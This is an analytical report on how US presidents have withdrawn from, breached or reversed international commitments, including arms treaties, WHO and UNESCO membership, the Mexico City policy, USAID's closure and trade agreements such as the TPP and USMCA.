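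Galbraith answers that her rule would not apply where Congress has since overridden the Senate's original consent. This exception probably covers Taiwan, but Rademaker points out that the president would decide whether Congress had overridden it. Congress could avoid the dispute by passing a statute that authorises the president to rejoin a treaty. In practice, a statute takes 60 Senate votes instead of 67. Congress approved a missile agreement with Moscow by statute in 1972, although senators have usually guarded their separate role in approving treaties.

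Because the ABM and INF treaties each had only two sides, US withdrawal left no treaty to rejoin, and any return would have required a new negotiation. Open Skies still had more than 30 members when Biden took office, but he decided that Russia's conduct made rejoining pointless, so the question of whether he could legally rejoin never arose.

### Whether a violated treaty is worth keeping

Supporters of the INF and Open Skies withdrawals can fairly object that little is lost by leaving a treaty the other side is violating. By 2019 the United States was obeying the INF Treaty's ban while Russia was breaking it, and five years of complaints had not changed that. If a treaty's purpose is compliance, Russia had already defeated the purpose of the INF Treaty, and the US withdrawal merely recognised this.

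The objection is strong for the INF Treaty, but the treaty still restrained Russia somewhat. Before 2019 Russia denied having the missile, which gave it a reason to keep the deployment small. In November 2024 it openly fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine, though it might have done so even under the treaty, given how little other agreements restrained it by then.

The objection is weaker for Open Skies, because Russia restricted some flights but allowed many others. It is weaker still for New START, because although Russia had stopped the inspections, the United States itself believed that Russia was broadly keeping to the caps, which were the part of the treaty that limited weapons.

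The United States could also suspend its treaty obligations without withdrawing. In 2011, after Russia had suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations towards Russia but remained a party. It suspended the INF Treaty in February 2019, which freed it to develop the missiles the treaty banned. Withdrawing six months later added little military freedom, but it meant that no later president could restore the treaty by lifting the suspension if Russia returned to compliance.

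## Leaving and rejoining UN bodies

A country that joins an international organisation accepts the legal status of a member, agrees to pay dues, and takes part in meetings and technical work. A government can reverse any one of these commitments and keep the others. From 2011 to 2018 the United States was a member of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, without paying its dues. In 2025 American scientists helped the World Health Organization (WHO) choose the next flu vaccine, although the president had already given notice of withdrawal and stopped all payments.

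### The right to leave the WHO

The drafters of the World Health Organization's constitution left out a withdrawal clause because they wanted every country to belong. Congress was uneasy about joining an organisation the United States could not leave, so U.S. Congress' *Providing for membership and participation by the United States* (1948), the joint resolution that authorised Harry Truman to join, reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, accepted this condition, and no other member has such a right.

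Donald Trump first gave notice of US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2020, over its handling of Covid-19. The withdrawal would have taken effect on 6 July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, but Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Because the notice period is one year, a new president can cancel any notice given in the last year of the previous president's term. Trump ordered the withdrawal again on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the UN received the notice two days later, so the notice period would end during his term.

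On 22 January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the withdrawal was complete.

### Whether the United States has left

The WHO disputes the US withdrawal because the United States has not paid its dues. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, puts the debt at $260.6 million, half of it for 2024, when Biden was president, and half for 2025. The State Department replied that the 1948 law does not make payment a condition of leaving, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*.

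One dispute is whether the United States must pay before it can leave the World Health Organization, or can leave and still owe the money. The other is whether the "current fiscal year" is the year of the notice or the year of the exit. *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, written by lawyers for Just Security, concludes that payment is a condition and that the United States is still a member. It quotes the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who explained in 1947 that the country would pay "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements".

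That remark shows that the Senate expected the dues to be paid, but it is consistent with both readings. The law's wording is better evidence. It grants the right to withdraw and then adds the payment requirement after "Provided, however", a phrase that usually limits the text just before it in American statutes.

Other governments have avoided ruling directly on the US withdrawal. The WHO's executive board took no position in February 2026, and Israel was the only board member to speak about it, according to TAG24's *World Health Organization to decide on US withdrawal in May*. In May a World Health Assembly committee agreed, without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the US still owed about $280 million. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* quotes former WHO legal counsel Gian Luca Burci, who takes this to mean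 that the WHO has not accepted the withdrawal. His reading makes sense because only members have voting rights.

The dispute matters most for a later president who wants to return, because the Trump administration's refusal to pay may have made its withdrawal easier to undo. Seven Soviet-bloc countries announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving the WHO, which listed them as "inactive members". All of them had returned by 1956 after making a token payment, without having to join again. If the United States has the same status, a president in 2029 could settle the debt and resume membership. If the exit was valid, Congress might insist on a Senate vote or a new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025).

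### What the WHO lost

US contributions to the WHO had ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over the previous decade, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2017, updated March 2026) by KFF, a health research group. Prothom Alo puts the usual US share of the WHO's funding at about 18%.

The WHO cut its base budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, or 21%. The full programme budget, which also covers emergency operations and polio eradication, fell by only 9%, to $6.2 billion. The WHO also halved its senior management and, by KFF's count, eliminated almost 3,000 positions, 22% of its staff. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported only about 1,300 dismissals, presumably because some of the positions were vacant or their holders left voluntarily. It also noted that several other countries had reduced their support, so the American exit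 does not account for the whole cut.

The effect on disease surveillance is harder to quantify. HHS reports that it recalled all American staff from WHO offices and suspended or ended "hundreds" of joint activities. American experts had supported the WHO's reference laboratories and joined its outbreak investigation teams. The Congressional Research Service warned that the United States, for its part, might lose access to virus samples and data on the spread of disease. The administration hopes to get this information through agreements with individual countries. The day after the exit, public health experts told Fortune (2026) that it could cripple polio eradication and the search for new viruses.

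### UNESCO

The United States has left UNESCO twice, returned twice, and given notice to leave a third time.

| Took effect | Step | President | Stated reason | Arrears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1984 | Exit | Ronald Reagan | Politicised programmes and bias against the West | – |
| 2003 | Return | George W. Bush | UNESCO had reformed | – |
| 2011 | Payments stopped | Barack Obama | UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member | Began to build up |
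| December 2018 | Exit | Donald Trump | Bias against Israel, lack of reform and mounting arrears | Unpaid |
| 2023 | Return | Joe Biden | China's growing influence in UNESCO | Agreed to pay about $619 million |
| 31 December 2026 | Exit due | Donald Trump | Palestine's membership and "divisive" social causes | – |

The Trump administration gave notice of the third US exit from UNESCO in July 2025, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. The United States will leave at the end of December 2026 unless it cancels the notice. UNESCO had expected and prepared for this. Euronews (2025) reported that the United States provided about 8% of UNESCO's budget, so the financial damage should be much smaller than at the WHO.

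The first Trump administration gave the arrears as one of its reasons for the second exit, although the United States itself had run them up.

### Which reversals followed a change of party

Since 2017, Trump has moved to withdraw the United States from both the WHO and UNESCO, Biden has reversed both decisions, and Trump has moved to withdraw from both again. A change of party does not always fully explain the timing. Trump first tried to leave the WHO more than three years into his first term, because of a pandemic that was unforeseen when he was elected.

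The older cases follow changes of party much less closely. Reagan withdrew the United States from UNESCO almost four years after replacing a Democrat. Bill Clinton, also a Democrat, did not rejoin during his eight years in office, and the United States returned under George W. Bush, a Republican. A foreign government that used the president's party to predict US membership would have been wrong about both Clinton and Bush.

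Obama stopped paying UNESCO because of laws passed in 1990 and 1994, not because of electoral turnover. The laws barred American funding for any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member, and he had no power to waive them. A statute can therefore force a president to stop honouring a commitment he would prefer to keep. Biden could promise to pay the arrears only because Congress had allowed a waiver in December 2022.

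### A seat that others must grant

The UN General Assembly elects the Human Rights Council's 47 members to three-year terms, so a country that gives up its seat must win an election to get it back. Trump gave up the American seat in June 2018. Biden sent observers from February 2021, but the United States did not regain its vote until January 2022, after winning election the previous October.

That term had already ended when Trump signed another order in February 2025. The order ended American participation and funding, abolished the post of US representative to the Council and ruled out seeking a new seat, according to UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Under a president who took office in January 2029, the US probably could not vote on the Council before January 2030.

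### The order to leave 66 bodies

The February 2025 order also required the secretary of state to review every international organisation and treaty the United States belonged to. That review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It directs agencies to withdraw the country from 35 non-UN bodies and 31 UN bodies. As its legal basis, it cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", but no particular statute.

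The list is very mixed. It includes:

- scientific and energy bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Renewable Energy Agency
- groups that study trade in cotton, timber, lead and zinc
- legal and democratic bodies, such as the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutions
- security groups, including the Global Counterterrorism Forum and an agreement against piracy in Asia
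- UN agencies and offices, such as the UN Population Fund, UN Women and four of the UN's regional economic commissions

Many of the listed UN bodies have no membership to resign. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is part of the UN's own staff. Withdrawing from these bodies can only mean ending participation or funding, which the memorandum orders "to the extent permitted by law". That limit could matter because the United States is still a UN member and owes dues to the UN's general budget, which pays for several of the listed offices. The United States can stop attending a regional commission's meetings and still be liable for part of its costs. A UN member that owes at least two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

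The clearest formal step since then is the notice to leave the UN climate convention. The memorandum told agencies to act "as soon as possible" but set no deadline and required no public report, so it is hard to tell how many of the other 65 exits are complete. It is harder still because, according to Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), the administration had been withdrawing from the work of at least some of these bodies before it announced that it was leaving.

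### What a period of absence costs

A country that rejoins a UN body regains the right to attend its meetings, but it cannot go back and take part in decisions made in its absence. In May 2025, 124 countries approved a WHO agreement on preparing for pandemics, and the United States did not take part in the vote. Members then negotiated an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. A later administration could join or reject the agreement, but to reopen the text it would need the consent of governments that had already compromised over it.

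Withdrawal does less damage where Americans took part in a body's work before leaving. They helped negotiate the 2024 revision of the WHO's health regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks. Trump has refused to be bound by the revision, but if a successor accepted it, the rules would already reflect American ideas.

Absence also reduces a country's influence over appointments. The WHO will elect a new director-general in May 2027, the same month the suspension of US voting rights is due to begin. The winner's five-year term will probably cover most of the next US president's term. Trump's officials complain that none of the WHO's nine leaders has been American, but an American is unlikely to win an election that the US boycotts.

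China became UNESCO's largest contributor while the United States was not a member, which was Biden's main reason for rejoining. The United States also had no vote when UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

Membership would not have guaranteed a better result. In October 2026 the United States voted in the General Assembly against a declaration on pandemics. It passed with the support of 153 countries, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

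### Saving money and forcing reform

The administration argues that the United States paid far too much for the WHO. According to HHS, the country recently averaged $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. But members can stop voluntary contributions at any time, so the United States had to leave only to save the dues, about a sixth of the total. The $570 million also seems to reflect unusually generous years during the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service puts average voluntary funding between 2012 and 2024 at $237 million. Some of the savings will go toward replacing the WHO's work, including through the new bilateral health agreements.

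Supporters of withdrawal also hope that it will force organisations to reform. The best evidence for this is UNESCO, which made institutional changes before the United States returned in 2003. But the United States had stayed out for 19 years, and Bush had another motive for returning. He announced the decision in September 2002, in the same speech in which he asked the UN to act against Iraq.

The WHO has shrunk since 2025, but having fewer managers does not address the administration's complaints that it responded slowly to Covid-19 and trusted China too much. HHS maintains that the WHO made no meaningful reforms after the pandemic, which suggests that the 2020 withdrawal notice achieved little. However, Biden cancelled that notice after six months, so the threat had hardly been tested. In May 2026 the WHO's members began a joint review of how global health bodies are organised. The review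 may lead to some of the changes that Washington wanted, though American officials are not there to argue for them.

Threats to leave have not always worked on governments that are used to them. In July 2026 the United States warned that it would reassess its funding and engagement if the General Assembly gave Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, another four years. The Assembly extended his term by an overwhelming vote (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). The United States had already abandoned the Human Rights Council and stopped paying several UN bodies, so other governments may have doubted that backing down would bring the money back.

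## Foreign aid rules and the closure of USAID

A new administration can reverse an aid commitment by changing the rules on who may receive the money, or by closing the organisation that delivers it. A successor can change a rule back within days, but reopening a closed organisation takes much longer because its staff have found other jobs and many of its clinics have shut. Since January 2025 the United States has tightened the Mexico City policy on abortion and closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most of its civilian aid.

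### The Mexico City policy

In 1973, Congress prohibited the use of American aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. The Mexico City policy goes further by barring US funding for foreign groups that provide or promote such abortions, even if they pay for that work with other donors' money. It makes exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life.

Ronald Reagan's administration announced the Mexico City Policy at a UN conference in that city in 1984. The dates and amounts below come from KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated 2026).

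| Date | Who acted | Change | Aid covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1984 | Reagan | Announced, in force from 1985 | Family planning, $300–600 million a year |
| 22 January 1993 | Clinton | Rescinded | – |
| October 1999 | Congress | Imposed a modified version for one year, in a deal to pay the US debt to the UN | Family planning |
| 22 January 2001 | George W. Bush | Restored | Family planning |
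| 23 January 2009 | Obama | Rescinded | – |
| 23 January 2017 | Trump | Restored and enlarged | Most global health aid, $7.3 billion |
| 28 January 2021 | Biden | Rescinded | – |
| 24 January 2025 | Trump | Restored | Global health aid |
| 26 February 2026 | Trump | Enlarged again | Most non-military aid, up to $39.8 billion |

Every change of party in the White House since 1993 has switched the policy within eight days of the inauguration.

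The 2026 version also covers American charities and international organisations, and the State Department can apply it to foreign governments. It adds bans on promoting "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology". C-Fam, a group that supports the change, argues that American money had still been reaching abortion providers through humanitarian programmes, US-registered charities and the UN.

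Earlier presidents mostly used memoranda, but Trump put the 2026 version into federal regulations, which usually take longer to undo. However, Think Global Health notes that the administration never opened the rules to public comment, so a successor could probably repeal them without public comment too. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Final Rule* (2026) adds that the rules bind a group only once they are in its funding agreement, and that the department can waive them. A Democratic president in 2029 might therefore need months, but probably not years, to remove the policy completely.

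### What the alternation reveals

The policy changes because Americans elect a new president, not because of events in the countries that receive the aid, so researchers can treat each change as a natural experiment. They compare countries that depend heavily on US family planning aid with countries that receive little, and check whether the gap between them changes when the policy does. Factors that affect both groups equally do not change the gap.

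*United States Aid Policy and Induced Abortion in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Brooks, Bendavid and Miller, 2019) applied this method to survey data on 743,691 women in 26 countries between 1995 and 2014. While Bush's version was in force, abortions in the more dependent countries rose by 4.8 per 10,000 woman-years relative to the others (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.1), an increase of about 40%. Use of modern contraception fell by 13.5% and pregnancies rose by 12%, probably because the groups that lost funding were also major suppliers of contraceptives.

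If an increase of 4.8 abortions per 10,000 woman-years is a 40% rise, the normal rate is only about 12, so the surveys must miss many abortions. *How US government restrictions on foreign aid for abortion services backfired*, by the same researchers, argues that under-reporting would create a false effect only if it varied with both the policy and each country's dependence on American aid. If the policy made women more reluctant to report abortions, the true increase would be larger than the estimate.

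The study also compares 2001–2008, when the policy was in force, with equal periods before and after it, 1995–2000 and 2009–2014, so a steady trend in the dependent countries would roughly cancel out. An earlier study by Bendavid, Avila and Miller covered 20 African countries from 1994 to 2008 and found that women's odds of having an abortion were 2.55 times as high after Bush restored the policy, according to a KFF review of 71 studies. The earlier study is weaker because its data end before the policy was lifted again.

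Brooks and her colleagues studied the 2017 expansion in eight African countries, using data from 2014 to 2019. Stanford FSI's *U.S. Policy on Global Aid Curtailed Family Planning Services in Africa* reports that health facilities in the more dependent countries provided 6% less family planning and that births rose by 5.7%. Eight countries is a small sample, and the data again cover only one policy switch.

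*US Presidential Party switches are mirrored in global maternal mortality* (Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 150 countries from 1985 to 2023. It estimates that a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president adds 44.7 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, or 10.5%, in countries with above-median dependence on US aid. For Africa alone the estimate is 43.8, but the confidence interval includes zero (−2.7 to 90.4).

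This result is less secure than the one on abortion. The mortality figures are partly modelled. More seriously, the gap in maternal mortality between the two groups of countries shrank from about 445 to 120 over the period, and the years with the policy came about six years earlier, on average, than the years without it. A steady decline in the gap would therefore produce an apparent effect of about 54 deaths even if the policy did nothing. The gap did narrow most visibly when the policy was not in force, which counts against the policy. But the paper's robustness checks, such as controlling for income and leaving out the pandemic years, don't directly correct for a steady decline.

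*US foreign aid restrictions and maternal and children's health* (Kavakli and Rotondi, 2022) also associates the policy with higher maternal and child mortality, and finds less harm where other donors provided more money. There is fairly good evidence that the policy reduces contraceptive use and increases abortions in African countries that depend on US aid. Supporters who mainly want to keep American money away from abortion providers could accept that evidence and still favour the policy.

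Rescinding the policy does not immediately undo its effects. Some people interviewed in Nepal after Obama's repeal thought the policy was still in force, according to KFF's review. A clinic that closed for lack of funds also has to find staff and premises before it can reopen. Still, most of the organisations survived each Republican presidency and could apply for American money again.

### How the administration closed USAID

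On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid, which he said was often contrary to American interests and values. Within days the State Department told groups to stop work that the United States had already agreed to fund. *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission* (Kent, 2026) describes a paediatrician in Tanzania who was told to stop while introducing new treatments for children with HIV. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, soon exempted life-saving aid, but the exemption left out family planning, and many groups had trouble getting paid even for exempt work.

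In February the administration put most USAID staff on leave and began dismissing them. Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency led the cuts, boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". By March the administration had cancelled more than 80% of the agency's programmes, according to *Aid cut, lives lost*. The State Department took over the remaining programmes on 1 July.

By March 2026 the government had ended about 6,780 of USAID's 7,510 awards, or 90%, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Dean cites in *More than Fourteen Million People Will Die Because Trump Killed USAID*. The government had committed $79.1 billion to those awards since they began. That total includes money already spent, so it does not measure savings. Dean also reports that more than 90% of the agency's roughly 13,600 staff lost their jobs.

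A 1998 statute established USAID as a separate agency, so only Congress could legally abolish it. But the administration could stop most of the agency's work without abolishing it, by removing almost all of its staff and programmes.

### Cancelling money that Congress had approved

Congress had already approved much of the money that the administration stopped. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who does not want to spend approved funds may ask Congress to cancel them and can withhold them for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money.

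In July 2025 Congress agreed, at the president's request, to cancel about $9 billion of approved spending, including about $8 billion for foreign aid and other international programmes. Senators cannot filibuster such a request, and the Senate approved it by 51 votes to 48.

In late August, Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion. This time the fiscal year would end, on 30 September, before the 45 days were up, so money due to expire on that date would lapse even if Congress ignored the request. The Government Accountability Office considers this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, illegal.

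The courts gave aid groups some protection for work they had finished and much less for future work. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block an order requiring the government to pay nearly $2 billion for completed work. But on 26 September it let the administration withhold about $4 billion of the expiring funds, reasoning that the 1974 act probably did not allow aid groups to sue. This was an emergency order and did not finally decide the case. Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports that in a suit over the mass cancellations, a judge dismissed three claims but let 15 others proceed.

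### Estimates of deaths

The highest death tolls attributed to the aid cuts are forecasts. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* estimated that sustained cuts would cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million children under five. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Insists 'Zero' Children Died From USAID Cuts* (2026) gives the range as 8.5 to 19.7 million and describes these as conditional projections, not recorded deaths.

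Impact Counter, a model built by Brooke Nichols of Boston University, estimates about 781,000 deaths in the first year, two thirds of them children. The New Republic's *Elon Musk Spirals All Weekend Over His Deadly USAID Cuts* lists Boston University and Impact Counter as separate estimates, but HeadTopics' *Usaid chiusa* shows that they come from the same project. The *Lancet* forecast averages well over two million deaths a year, about three times the Impact Counter rate. The difference may partly reflect health services deteriorating over time, but it also suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the model used.

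Direct observations cover far fewer people. The New Republic quotes the journalist Nicholas Kristof on a new working paper that found a 26% rise in deaths among people on HIV drugs in the first year. In South Sudan, Kristof met a man whose wife and baby had died after she gave birth at home because the local clinic had closed. For *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts*, Daniel, Augustine and colleagues (2026) spoke to the parents of three children who died after losing services. Nobody can prove that a particular patient would have lived had services continued, although in some of these cases it seems likely.

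The number of deaths caused by the cuts is very uncertain, but Rubio and Musk's claim that there were none is not credible. Musk argued in July 2026 that private foundations had enough money to replace the lost aid. Even if they did, many clinics closed because nobody replaced it in time.

### What protected PEPFAR

George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003, under a statute that both parties supported. GZERO Media's *The world has the tools to end AIDS* credits the programme with saving 26 million lives. If bipartisan support and a statute could protect any aid programme from a hostile administration, they should have protected PEPFAR.

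Bipartisan support mainly protected PEPFAR's budget. In July 2025 Republican senators insisted on removing a $400 million cut to the programme from the package of cancellations. But support had already weakened. Republicans held up the programme's renewal in 2023 because they wanted to apply the Mexico City policy to it, and the short extension that Congress eventually passed expired in March 2025.

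PEPFAR continued because most of its statute is permanent. But the statute did not require the president to keep particular contracts or staff, and USAID had run much of the programme. American HIV funding fell from $8 billion in 2024 to $6 billion in 2025, according to GZERO Media. Common Dreams' *'I Will Take Him to Where the Graves Are'* reports that PEPFAR's spending fell by 20% in South Sudan, where it had supported about 95% of people on HIV treatment, with cuts of 45% to prevention and 35% to testing.

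The administration is replacing the old system with five-year agreements under which recipient governments pay more of the cost. It had negotiated 36 of a planned 71 by December 2026. These agreements give Washington more leverage over each country. In September the administration ended health funding for Zimbabwe, which had refused to share sensitive health data, and it is phasing PEPFAR out of South Africa in a dispute over land policy. *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026) reported in July that 120 HIV awards run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would expire in September with no concrete replacement.

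### What Congress has restored

Congress has restored aid budgets more fully than aid services. It gave the State Department $9.4 billion for global health in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, a Senate committee has proposed $9.7 billion and the House $8.8 billion, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

The Senate bill would also require the department to make available "not less than" the listed amounts, and it would keep PEPFAR's money available for five years. The longer period would make a pocket rescission harder, since an administration could not just wait until September for new funds to expire, but it would also give an administration more time to delay payments.

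Congressional approval still does not guarantee that aid money will be paid, and any pledge to share AI's benefits through yearly budgets would have the same problem. Congress approved $607.5 million for family planning in 2026, but the administration plans to withhold or redirect about $605 million of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked State Department Budget Shows $888M Moving to US Firms* (2026). No court has ruled on whether that is legal.

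### What a later administration could rebuild

Suppose the parties alternate in power every four years and only one of them wants a certain health service. If the other party suspends funding and the service can restart at once, it runs half the time. If the other party closes the organisation that provides it and rebuilding takes three years, the full service runs for only one year in eight. The party that wants the service may reasonably decide that rebuilding is not worth the cost.

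A president who took office in 2029 could ask Congress for money on the first day but would still have to recruit thousands of people who know how to run aid programmes. Many partner organisations would also have to rehire. Indonesia's largest association of people with HIV has shrunk from 150 employees to about 30, according to HeadTopics. Experienced staff might hesitate to return to jobs that could disappear after the next election.

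Some losses, such as gaps in survey data, are permanent. USAID paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, the main source of data on pregnancies and abortions in Brooks, Bendavid and Miller's 2019 study. The administration ended that funding in early 2025. Private money later kept part of the programme going, but the missed interviews cannot be carried out retrospectively.

A later president might not want to restore the old system in full. *After US aid upheaval* (Smart, 2026) reports that governments and local organisations at a July 2026 conference welcomed having more control under the new agreements but doubted that they had the money and capacity to maintain services. If they can find both, their clinics will depend less on American elections. The United States could have handed over programmes gradually, while the staff who ran them were still employed, and seen whether the recipients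 could maintain them.

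## Trade agreements abandoned or breached

Since 2017 the United States has abandoned one large trade agreement before it took effect, renegotiated another and breached several that remain in force. A government that raises a tariff above the level it promised breaches the agreement but remains a member, and can still demand low tariffs from the other members. They then have to choose between retaliating and continuing to honour the agreement. If the government withdraws instead, they are released from their obligations to it, usually after a period of notice.

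### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

Twelve countries, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and Vietnam, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in Auckland on 4 February 2016. Together they produced about two fifths of the world's output. The agreement would have removed most tariffs between them and set common rules on patents, data flows, labour rights and state-owned companies. The United States had proposed many of these rules, and the other countries had accepted them to get better access to the American market.

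Barack Obama planned the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) as a congressional-executive agreement, so he needed only a simple majority in each chamber. A 2015 law committed Congress to voting on such agreements quickly and without amendments, but only 28 House Democrats supported it. In the 2016 presidential race, Donald Trump campaigned against the TPP from the start, and Hillary Clinton, who had praised it as secretary of state, came out against it in October 2015. Obama never submitted it for a vote.

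Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) on 23 January 2017, his first full weekday in office. In *Withdrawal of the United States From the Trans-Pacific Partnership Negotiations and Agreement* (2017), the White House told the US trade representative to withdraw the country "as a signatory" and to pursue bilateral deals instead. The TPP had not taken effect, so the withdrawal removed a signature and involved no notice period. Qiu (2017), in *Trump orders TPP withdrawal*, called the withdrawal a "signature if not symbolic campaign promise". "Symbolic" seems fair, because the TPP did not have a majority in Congress. Clinton might have changed her mind about the agreement again in office, but she would also have needed a majority to pass it.

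The US withdrawal prevented the TPP from taking effect. Unless every signatory ratified it, the agreement needed ratification by countries with 85% of the group's combined output, and the United States accounted for about 60%. The other eleven countries signed a replacement, the CPTPP, in March 2018. It had no output requirement, needed only six ratifications, and took effect that December.

The eleven remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership kept most of the original text but suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property. The suspended provisions included several that the United States had wanted. One protected the test data behind biologic drugs, which are made from living cells, for at least eight years, or for five years plus other safeguards. Others extended copyright to 70 years after an author's death and let investors bring claims over contracts with governments.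 Suspending these provisions instead of deleting them made it easier to bring the United States back, although all the members would have to agree to restore them.

### Why Biden did not rejoin

Joe Biden was vice president when Obama signed the TPP, but as a candidate he said he would not join it on the original terms. As president he never tried to renegotiate them. He rejoined the Paris Agreement with a signature on his first day, but joining the CPTPP would have required the consent of its members and a vote in Congress to cut American tariffs. The law that guaranteed a quick vote expired in 2021. Trade unions and many Democrats still opposed the agreement, and fighting for it would have split Biden's party over a policy that few voters were asking for.

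In 2022 Biden offered Asian countries the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework instead of rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP). The framework covered supply chains, clean energy and corruption but did not lower American tariffs. Its chapter on trade rules stalled in late 2023 after Senate Democrats objected. By then Trump was calling the framework "TPP Two" and promising to end it.

### NAFTA and the agreement that replaced it

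Trump also threatened to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had governed trade with Canada and Mexico since 1994. He used the threat to reopen the terms. Talks began in August 2017, and the three countries signed the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) in November 2018. It kept most trade duty-free but tightened the conditions. For example, a car had to get 75% of its value from North America to avoid tariffs, up from 62.5% under NAFTA.

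The deal changed again after the Democrats won control of the House. They would not approve the agreement without stronger enforcement of labour rights. They also insisted on removing a clause that gave biologic drugs ten years of protection, a longer period than in the clause that the eleven Pacific countries had suspended. The three governments amended the text in December 2019, and Congress approved it by 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. The USMCA replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020.

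Renegotiating an agreement under threat of withdrawal disrupts partners less than withdrawing from it, because the old agreement stays in force until the new one is ready. But partners learn that a threat to leave can win concessions, so they have to expect more threats.

### The sunset clause and the 2026 review

The USMCA was the first American free trade agreement with a built-in end date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the first Trump administration wanted the agreement to come up for renewal after five years, while Canada and Mexico objected that this would deter investment. They compromised on a 16-year term, with a review after six years:

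1. If all three heads of government confirm in writing that they want to continue, the agreement runs for another 16 years and the next review comes within six.
2. If any of them does not, the countries meet every year until all three agree to an extension.
3. If they never agree, the USMCA expires on 1 July 2036.

The USMCA requires regular reviews, and a separate clause lets any member leave on six months' notice. Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative who negotiated the agreement, argued that the reviews gave Congress more oversight than it had over "eternal" agreements. A president can also let the USMCA lapse by declining to renew it, whereas ending NAFTA required a president to act.

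Trump declined to renew the USMCA on 1 July 2026, while Canada and Mexico supported renewal. His administration refused to "rubber stamp" the agreement, citing trade deficits with both countries and Chinese goods and investment passing through Mexico, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Electoral turnover cannot explain the refusal, because Trump had negotiated the agreement himself.

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) remains in force, and the three countries can still renew it at any time before it expires. Two US presidential elections will take place before then, so a later president could reverse the US refusal to renew without negotiating a new agreement. Until the countries renew it, a company planning a car factory in Mexico can count on at most ten more years of duty-free access.

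The talks have made limited progress. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Trump for just under 20 minutes on 18 November and described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). Nine days later, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said her government had settled about 90 American complaints about trade barriers, but no American official had confirmed this, according to *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (The Rio Times, 2026). In October, the US trade representative began consulting the public on the next review, in 2027.

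### Appeals at the World Trade Organization

The United States has disabled part of the World Trade Organization (WTO) while remaining a member. The WTO, which absorbed the GATT in 1995, added an Appellate Body of seven judges whose rulings were binding in practice. Three judges hear each appeal, and every WTO member must consent to each appointment.

In May 2016 Obama's administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, complaining that his rulings strayed beyond the disputes before him. Trump's administration blocked all appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 the body had fewer than the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. Biden's administration kept the block but took part in talks on reform. In 2022 WTO members set a goal of restoring a working dispute settlement system by 2024, which they missed. Trump's second administration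 has continued to block appointments.

American trade lawyers of both parties made a serious complaint that the judges had invented obligations governments never accepted, particularly limits on duties against goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices. Withholding consent to an appointment is also not clearly a breach, since the rules allow every member to do it. But it left the commitment to accept binding rulings without force, because a country that loses can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and the ruling never takes effect.

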